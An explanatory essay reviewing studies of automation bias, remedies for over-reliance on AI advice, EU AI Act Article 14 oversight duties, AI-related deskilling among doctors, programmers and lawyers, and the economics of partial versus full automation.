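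### Dell’Acqua's recruiters

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) reports an early experiment on whether people pay less attention when AI is better. It starts from a model in which checking takes effort, so people check only when the AI seems likely enough to be wrong. Suppose a recruiter checks the AI's assessment of a candidate only if it has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. As the AI gets more accurate, fewer assessments meet that threshold, so the recruiter checks fewer of them. In the model, this can make the final decisions worse until the AI becomes nearly perfect.

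Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to decide from each CV whether the candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The candidates' data came from an international survey that had tested their mathematics, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and Dell'Acqua measured the recruiters' performance on the other 32.

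Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and looked at more of the information than those with the 85% AI. They also followed the AI less often and made slightly better decisions. The difference in decisions was statistically significant when Dell'Acqua scored recruiters partly on how confident they were, but not when the score counted only right and wrong decisions.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out the accuracy of each group from the paper's estimates:

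| AI | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI scored about ten points lower than they would have by following its every recommendation. Collins concludes that they relied on the AI too little, and that the company should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

This is a fair objection to using a worse AI on purpose, which Dell'Acqua suggests might sometimes be sensible. The experiment is better evidence that people try less hard with an AI they believe is good, though even that result may depend on how an employer describes the AI. Collins points out that the instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and the worse one "well", and that their wording differed in several other ways, so the percentages may have had little effect.

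### What happens when professionals get wrong advice

The AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment made its own mistakes, but other researchers have planted errors to see whether professionals notice them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

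Doctors who received only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

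The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which wrong recommendations reduced professionals' accuracy to well below the baseline without advice. An AI that is wrong half the time is also unrealistic. It does more damage than a good one, but doctors should spot its errors more easily because they have more chances to become suspicious.

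Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors many chances to catch an AI's errors. In two online experiments, 105 and 118 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

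| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness as judged for the "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness as judged for the "less sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
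| Correct judgement | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment the drug had no effect, yet on average the doctors thought it worked moderately well even for the patients they considered less sensitive.

In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions helped to hide the AI's mistake. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. Anyone who looked only at each group's recovery rate would have thought the labels were right. To find the mistake, a doctor had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. The same thing could happen to a bank that lends mostly to people its AI approves, and so learns little about those the AI rejects.

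Vinas and colleagues warn that their task was artificial. In practice, a doctor would know the patient's history and might ask whether anyone had tested the AI. They had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, in which they did not present the labels as coming from an AI. The doctors' mistake may therefore come more from trusting labels than from trusting AI.

Experts in another field caught more errors, but still missed over half. In *EduPanel* (2026), they reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. The experts caught 44% of these errors overall, including 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

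False alarms matter a lot when errors are rare. If an AI got 50 of 1,000 ratings wrong, reviewers like these would catch 22 of the errors and object to 95 correct ratings, so only about one objection in five would be right. If the AI got 20 wrong, about one objection in twelve would be right. A reviewer who keeps raising false alarms may reasonably learn to keep quiet, but that lets real errors through.

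Some evidence suggests the problem is smaller in ordinary work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine tested online workers or gave experts tasks unlike those in their jobs. All four that found none tested experts on realistic tasks, and the three other studies that did so found only weak effects. People may check more carefully when they know the work and care about the result. But the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were also experts doing a familiar task, and incorrect advice still affected them badly.

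*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments in a trial with real patients. The chatbot interviewed some patients before they saw a specialist and gave the doctor an assessment. The doctors' notes on these patients were practically indistinguishable from their notes on other patients, so there was no sign that they adopted the chatbot's views wholesale. But doctors who ignored the chatbot would have written the same notes, and the comparison does not show how they would have handled a serious error in the assessment.

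### Remedies and what they cost in time

#### Answering first

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. *Trusting the Tool* lists this as one of the methods that reduce over-reliance. This method takes longer because the reviewer has to do the task as well as check the AI's answer.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors analyse cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave their own first. In both groups, the AI then wrote a comparison of the two analyses.

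| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% | – |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Answering first added 57 seconds per case, or 9%, but this difference could have been due to chance. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or 15%, and statistically significant. Doctors who answered first did not score better overall, and they did significantly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who saw the AI's analysis first.

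These results don't show that answering first is useless against errors, because the researchers did not plant any. The AI also scored higher than the doctors, so relying on it less was likely to lower their scores.

Having the doctor answer first also had an unexpected side effect, because the AI could see her answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's three diagnoses included all of the doctor's 48% of the time when she went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The doctor may have thought she was getting a second opinion when the AI was partly repeating hers. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's, which would take her no extra time.

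People who answer first can still change a right answer to a wrong one, as the experts did in the tissue study. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that 420 primary care doctors were more likely to change their initial decision if the AI disagreed with it, especially if the AI recommended treatment. In *EduPanel*, experts revised only 17% of their ratings after seeing a correct AI rating and 21% after seeing a planted error. Revising so few ratings protected them from most of the errors, but they also made little use of the AI when it was right.

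#### Showing uncertainty

If reviewers know which answers are doubtful, they can spend their time on those. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three AI models from different families.

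Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial's summary gives no figures for time. Looking at a traffic light takes a second or two, but a red one helps only if the doctor then spends longer on the case.

The light is the kind of alarm Bainbridge recommended for faults too rare for people to watch for. Bainbridge also pointed out that somebody has to notice when such an alarm fails, and the light has this weakness too. Models from different families can probably spot an error a researcher has inserted, but they may be less good at spotting one they would all make themselves. If they missed one, the green light would make the doctor less careful.

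#### Explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer catch an AI's error, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out, and can otherwise increase it. A quotation with a page number helps a lawyer because she can look it up in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph on why a clause is standard practice gives her more to read and nothing to look up. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had based its advice on did not remove the effect.

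Bainbridge suggested going further and having the computer decide in ways and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. For example, an AI agent could stop after each step to show its sources, though this would lose part of the time that an AI chain saves.

#### Planted errors

An employer can also mix known errors into the work to keep reviewers alert and measure how much they miss. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain real errors, and adds 50 with planted ones. Reviewing takes 5% longer, and the share of documents with errors rises from 2% to almost 7%. If the reviewers catch 22 of the 50, the company can estimate that they catch 44% of similar errors, give or take 14 points. It also has to make sure no planted error reaches a customer.

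The experiments above used planted errors to test reviewers, but did not examine whether planting errors regularly makes people better at finding real ones. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Reviewers who know that the planted errors are tests might not lose trust in the AI, but they might start looking for the kind of error their employer tends to plant.

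### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
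- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 14, how much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. The article does not generally require a person to approve every output. When AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, however, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that people must catch. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

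These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 moved the start date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*. For AI built into products such as medical devices, machinery and lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the proposal for these changes altered the timing of the duties but not their content.

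The second item on the list will probably be hard to achieve through training alone, since planted errors misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their 20-hour course.

Critics often say that such rules can produce a reviewer who takes the blame without real control. A company could give someone a course on automation bias, a stop button and 200 decisions to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. When a bad decision gets through, the records will show that the reviewer approved it, even though nobody could have checked it properly in that time. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a court might well find that this arrangement breaks the law, but no court will apply the article for at least another year.

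Research suggests that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). If so, a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis may find it safer to agree. Her review then protects patients less than the hospital's description of its safeguards implies.

### Does doing part of the work help?

Defenders of partial automation can reply that Bainbridge's objection applies mainly to people who only watch or approve. A lawyer who negotiates a contract has to understand it, and may discover an error in the AI's draft while arguing about a clause. Having the AI draft and the lawyer negotiate would then be safer than having the AI do everything up to her signature.

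Bainbridge gives this reply some support. Operators who control a plant by hand notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for the job, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in other variables. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. The survey that found less automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks also gives the reply some support, but those experts were still advising on or approving an AI's answer, so the finding is better evidence about knowledge and motivation than about sharing the work.

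People who do part of a task themselves can still miss the AI's errors. In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, doctors made 60 treatment decisions and saw the result of each, but did not discover that the AI's labels were meaningless. Bainbridge also mentions an experiment in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator had to check the computer as well as make the decisions.

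None of these studies compared people who did part of a task with people who only approved the result. A researcher could test this by giving two groups of lawyers the same AI-drafted contracts with the same planted errors, and asking one group to negotiate them and the other only to approve them. The negotiators would probably notice a wrong price, because the supplier would bring it up. But they might be no more likely than the approvers to notice a missing clause if its absence favored the supplier, who would have no reason to mention it.

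## Does working with AI erode people's skills?

Lawyers usually learn to notice missing clauses by drafting contracts themselves. If AI takes over the drafting, an experienced lawyer may slowly get worse at noticing them, and a new one may never get good at it. Both are forms of deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

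People can also perform well with AI without having the skill themselves. A consultant who can't code may produce working code with ChatGPT without gaining or losing any skill, and her employer will only find out that she can't code when she has to work without it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test people without AI. They can compare an expert's unaided work before and after she starts using AI, or compare beginners who learned with AI to those who learned without it.

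### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. During colonoscopies, an AI marked possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Lenharo reports that the doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and had the AI on some days but not on others. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

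According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The margin of error for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study was not randomized, so differences in the patients or the season might explain part of the fall. It also can't distinguish a lost skill, which would need retraining, from reduced effort, which might recover within days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who keep using such tools can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without them. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less carefully when the tool is off, even if she still knows how to search.

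*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
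|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the harm in Poland may have been temporary.

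There are less reassuring explanations. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. For the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some loss of skill. The samples were also too small to rule out moderate harm. For the experienced doctors, a lasting fall from 28.3% to about 23% is within the margin of error.

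Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. The Polish result is concerning, but there is little evidence so far that AI permanently damages an experienced doctor's ability to find polyps.

The loss may be greater when people stop doing a task altogether. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which accountants lost access to automated accounting software (not AI) that they had relied on for more than a decade. The accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Polish doctors, by contrast, were still examining every patient's bowel themselves.

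### Never learning it

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people use AI to do something new. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write all of the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

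The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

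They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
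| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. They took two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything, but scored 26 points higher. However, the programmers chose how to use the AI, and more curious people may ask more questions and learn more. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter, objects that one of these groups has only two members. It also points out that the quiz didn't test writing code, and that remembering a 35-minute tutorial is very different from having a professional skill. These objections fairly limit how far the result generalizes, but they don't account for the 17-point gap between the randomly assigned groups.

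Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger but even shorter experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In one, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others.

Part of this gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped people who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right, and AI helped weak participants pass that filter. When they repeated the experiment and based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant. In the first experiment, the AI users also skipped more of the final problems. People don't forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour, so these results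 probably reflect missed practice and lower motivation rather than a lost skill.

A school experiment comes closer to ordinary learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises the results, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Pupils who practised high-school mathematics with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades on the practice problems, but 17% lower grades in an exam without AI. Other pupils used an AI tutor designed to give hints, which raised their practice grades without lowering their exam grades. Liu and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the tutor partly reduced the harm. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the standard version was helping.

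### Performing well only with the tool

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had never written code, as they attempted data-science tasks that the firm would normally give to a specialist. One group had ChatGPT and 20 minutes' training in using it. The other was trained to use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar resources. Each person received two of three 90-minute tasks, which the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone.

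The researchers scored the consultants' work against that of data scientists working without AI. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the other consultants on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. Those who already knew some coding matched the data scientists on coding and statistics. But the consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the rest when they all answered technical questions without it afterwards. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which lets people lift more only while they wear it.

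This result does not show that ChatGPT stopped anyone from learning. The ChatGPT users knew no less at the end than the comparison group, which had spent the same time on the same problems. Three hours may be too short to learn much data science by any method. Dropout could also distort the comparison if different kinds of people left each group. The paper gives its sample as 573 consultants, but 986 took part and only 487 submitted work.

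The consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse at predicting which problems it could solve, and they overestimated its abilities. A firm that relies on such consultants for technical work would therefore have people who can't do the work alone and are poor judges of when the AI can do it.

Longer use can have better results. Yao notes that in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support, agents who had been using the AI still handled chats faster when it temporarily failed than they had before they got it. Some of this gain may have come from ordinary experience, but the agents had also read many good replies and seen how customers responded.

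The longest randomised test for a profession lasted three months. In it, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, 2026) gave an AI drafting tool to two thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Nordqvist (*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 2026) reports that these lawyers' drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better than the other lawyers' after 10 days, and 0.38 better after 90. Independent attorneys marked the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

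After 90 days, the lawyers also reviewed a patent application without AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, although their AI-assisted drafts had improved more than the seniors'. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already understood the work could use it to improve.

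The finding for seniors suggests that using AI can sharpen an expert's judgement. The finding for juniors is much weaker than the headlines implied. Only 24 juniors did the unaided review, and just seven of those had worked without AI. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 0.9 standard deviations, so juniors could have gained as much as the seniors without the trial detecting it. The juniors with AI had both more high scores and more low ones, which might mean that some learned from the tool while others used it instead of thinking for themselves. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the trial. Google funded it, supplied the tool and employed six of the seven authors.

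A trial with law students found no harm to their reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI describes how University of Minnesota professors gave about 100 students a series of legal tasks. Some students could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the others only for editing at the end. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the early users produced better work faster, and still benefited when they no longer had the AI. But this was a single project, so AI may have helped the students understand one set of legal materials without making them better at analysing others.

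### Is partial automation worse for skills than full automation?

With partial automation, people keep practicing only the steps they still do themselves. If AI drafts a company's contracts and a lawyer negotiates them, she may become a better negotiator, because she has more time to negotiate, while her drafting gets rusty. Whether that decline matters depends on what she still needs to know about drafting.

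| Who does the step | Does the person practise the skill? | Does the person still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Yes | Yes |
| AI, and the person checks | Much less | Yes, to judge the result |
| AI, and nobody checks | No | Only if the AI fails or the company stops using it |

The middle row is the worst combination for oversight because people still need a skill that their work no longer maintains. Full automation destroys the skill more thoroughly but may also remove the need for it. A company that plans to keep human checks for many years therefore has more reason to worry about deskilling than one that will soon stop checking.

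Partial automation can also improve a person's skill if the AI leaves the practice to them. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, but the player still had to choose every move. A lawyer would likewise benefit from practice negotiations against an AI that plays the supplier, but not from having an AI negotiate for her.

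#### Skills that stop mattering

Some surgeons argue that people can lose a skill without any harm. Keyhole surgery has replaced most open operations to remove the gallbladder, so younger surgeons have much less practice at the open version. Patients recover faster from the keyhole operation, and few would want to return to open surgery. Satellite navigation has made many drivers worse at finding their own way, and most seem to consider this a good trade.

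The usual reply is that the old skill still matters when the new method fails. If a patient bleeds seriously during keyhole surgery, the surgeon may have to switch to open surgery, and those patients are often the hardest to operate on. Yao similarly argues that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but not where it is absent or makes mistakes.

How much the loss matters depends on how often people work without the AI. Suppose that AI helps doctors find polyps in 7.6 more patients per hundred, as it did for the less experienced Norwegian doctors, and that their unaided detection falls by six per hundred, as in Poland. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies counted different things. A clinic would then find more polyps overall than it would without AI if it used AI on more than about 44% of its patients, and fewer if it used AI on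 a smaller share. If it used AI on 99%, the harm to the rest would be tiny compared with the gain.

This calculation covers doctors who have to replace the AI, but not those who have to correct it. The AI can overlook a growth in any patient, so a clinic that uses AI for everyone still benefits from doctors who can find growths themselves. Their skill would stop mattering only if they almost never noticed anything the AI had missed.

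Companies also can't easily predict which skills they will need again. The accountants' routine skills probably seemed obsolete for ten years. A company that has kept a few people in practice can return to the old way of working, while one that has automated the whole task may have to hire people who are becoming scarce everywhere.

### When AI does the work that juniors learn from

Junior staff have usually learned by doing simple work that somebody needed anyway, such as searching old contracts, writing first drafts or cleaning data. AI does much of this work well, so handing it over may also take away their training.

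Robots caused a similar problem in surgery before generative AI. Yao summarises a 2019 study by Matt Beane, who found that robotic surgery gave the expert at the console control of the whole procedure. Trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to practise. The robot automated little of the operation, but it removed the steps in which the expert had needed another person's help.

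AI can also raise the cost of training someone. Suppose a law firm pays a junior $100,000 a year, and her drafting would cost $90,000 to buy elsewhere. Training her costs the firm a net $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same drafting for $5,000, that cost rises to $95,000, unless the firm finds other useful work for her. The firm would pay this only if it expected her to stay, because a competitor could hire her as soon as she was good. Every firm may therefore prefer to let others do the training. Anthropic's shift away from junior hires may be an early example.

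AI's effect on research assistants in economics has been small so far. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used AI models to read the acknowledgements of 11,718 working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The share that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it. In the bureau's series on statistical methods, only two of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant, while eight disclosed using AI. Wallsten warns that he noticed this series only after looking through all of them, and that elsewhere credits did not fall most where authors disclosed using AI. Acknowledgements also appear long after the work is done, and authors may have changed how they thank people.

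Good AI-assisted work can hide gaps in people's skills from their employers. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that if AI most improves the work of the least skilled people, nobody will notice what they have failed to learn until they have to work without it or train someone else. The patent trial is consistent with this, since the juniors' drafts improved more than the seniors', but the juniors' unaided reviews did not improve on average. A partner who promoted people based on their drafts could put someone in charge of checking AI's work who had never learned how to do it.

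### Ways to preserve skills

#### Working without AI at times

Regular work without AI is the most obvious remedy, and Bainbridge suggested something similar for plant operators, but it may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after AI was introduced, about 34 each, and their unaided detection still fell. If it fell because they were making less effort, more unaided sessions might not have helped. None of the studies above randomly assigned people to regular periods without AI, so we can only guess how much unaided work people need.

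Practising without AI may also harm patients. If AI helps a less experienced doctor find polyps in 7.6 more patients per hundred, working without it one day in five means missing polyps in about 1.5 more patients per hundred overall. A clinic could avoid most of these misses by having the doctor search first and then turning on the AI for a second look, though the procedure would take longer. A law firm has an easier option, because a junior can practise on an old contract that nobody will use.

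Employers may struggle to enforce such a rule. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, around a quarter still did.

#### Reviewing AI drafts with a senior

A firm could have its juniors review AI drafts together with an experienced colleague. The juniors would see more contracts than they could write themselves, and the colleague could explain which errors matter and why. Cline objects that reviewing a document requires the expertise that people used to gain by drafting. For example, an experienced lawyer notices when a memo leaves out an important case because she once made that mistake and someone corrected her.

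Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement in a trial. The senior's explanations might make up for the missing drafting practice, particularly if the junior writes a short version before seeing the AI's. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' experiment needed little extra time to answer first, but a junior lawyer would need much more to draft a clause from scratch. The demand on the senior's time is probably a bigger problem. If experienced people's attention already limits how much AI work a firm can approve, each hour of teaching delays work that clients are waiting for.

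#### Giving hints before answers

The evidence is strongest for hints, because Bastani and colleagues' experiment compared them with both ordinary ChatGPT and no AI. Other results also support hints. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had asked the AI for hints solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 65% for those who had asked for answers and 77% for those who never had AI. But people chose whether to ask for hints, and those who had AI but ignored it solved the most, 89%, so the results partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

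Pupils in a lesson have little to do but learn. An employee with a deadline can ask another chatbot for the answer, and her company may prefer that she does if it wants the contract today. Hints therefore seem better suited to a training period than to everyday work.

#### Testing people without AI

An employer can see who has learned the skill by testing people without AI. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice, from 2018 to 2025. He looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less, and the difference was about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for international contests that ban AI, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

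Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds let through people who had used AI to support their practice and stopped those who had used it to avoid practising. The evidence is fragile, because he could not observe AI use directly, and solving a problem at the first attempt can also be a sign of a very good programmer. A law firm could still use the idea by requiring juniors to pass an unaided review, like the one in the patent trial, before they check AI drafts alone. The test would not teach anything to those who failed, but juniors who knew it was coming might use AI differently while they prepared.

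## Does the advantage of partial automation last as AI improves?

How long employers should keep people in practice depends on how long some steps will need a person, and on whether a person working with AI will still get better results than AI alone.

### The last hour of a ten-hour task

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and AI learns to do nine hours of it instantly, perfectly and for nothing. A worker who used to finish four tasks in a 40-hour week can now finish 40. Improving the AI's part can't raise that number any further, because that part already takes no time. Cutting the remaining hour to 30 minutes would double it to 80. Automating that hour too would remove the limit set by the worker's time, and output would then depend on how many machines the firm runs.

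The strongest case for full automation is that a worker has only 40 hours a week, while the firm can keep adding machines. That limit remains even if extra time lets the worker do the last step much better, as in the O-ring examples.

The limit matters less to a single firm than to a whole economy, which can't hire more people than it has. A firm can hire more people for the remaining hours, and it may not need the extra output. A legal department that needs 40 contracts a week gains nothing from being able to produce 4,000.

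### What the last human step does to wages and growth

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, works out the consequences with two production functions, one nested inside the other. The outer function combines two steps into a finished task:

T = [π × T₁ᵋ + (1 − π) × T₂ᵋ]^(1/ε), with ε below 0.

T₁ and T₂ are the amounts of each step, and π is the weight of the first. Because ε is negative, the steps are complements, and no amount of the first can make up for a shortage of the second. The inner function gives the amount of each step, treating people and machines as substitutes whose work, in the simplest version, is added together. Machines can do both steps under full automation, but only people can do the second under partial automation.

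The next table uses invented numbers for illustration. An economy has 100 workers, the two steps matter equally, ε is −1, and a machine does as much as a worker. Output starts at 100 and the wage at 1. Labour's share is the part of total income that goes to workers.

| Machines | Partial: output | Partial: wage | Partial: labour's share | Full: output | Full: labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
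| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% | 200 | 50% |
| 300 | 300 | 2.25 | 75% | 400 | 25% |
| 900 | 360 | 3.24 | 90% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 396 | 3.92 | 99% | 10,000 | 1% |

Under partial automation, the first 100 machines replace people on the first step, and those people move to the second. Labour's share falls and wages don't change. Once everyone works on the second step, each new machine makes human work scarcer relative to machines, so wages and labour's share rise, but output can never exceed 400. If machines can also do the second step, output keeps growing with the number of machines, while the wage stays at 1.

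The flat wage depends on machines being perfect substitutes for people. Growiec also considers the case where they are imperfect substitutes. Wages then rise under full automation, but more slowly than output.

With 900 machines, workers in the illustration earn 324 in total under partial automation, but only 100 under full automation. The owners of the machines earn 36 under partial automation and 900 under full automation. Full automation produces enough extra output to compensate every worker and still leave the owners far richer, but nothing in the model makes the owners share it. Growiec expects full automation to increase inequality more than partial automation, assuming that fewer people own machines than have valuable skills.

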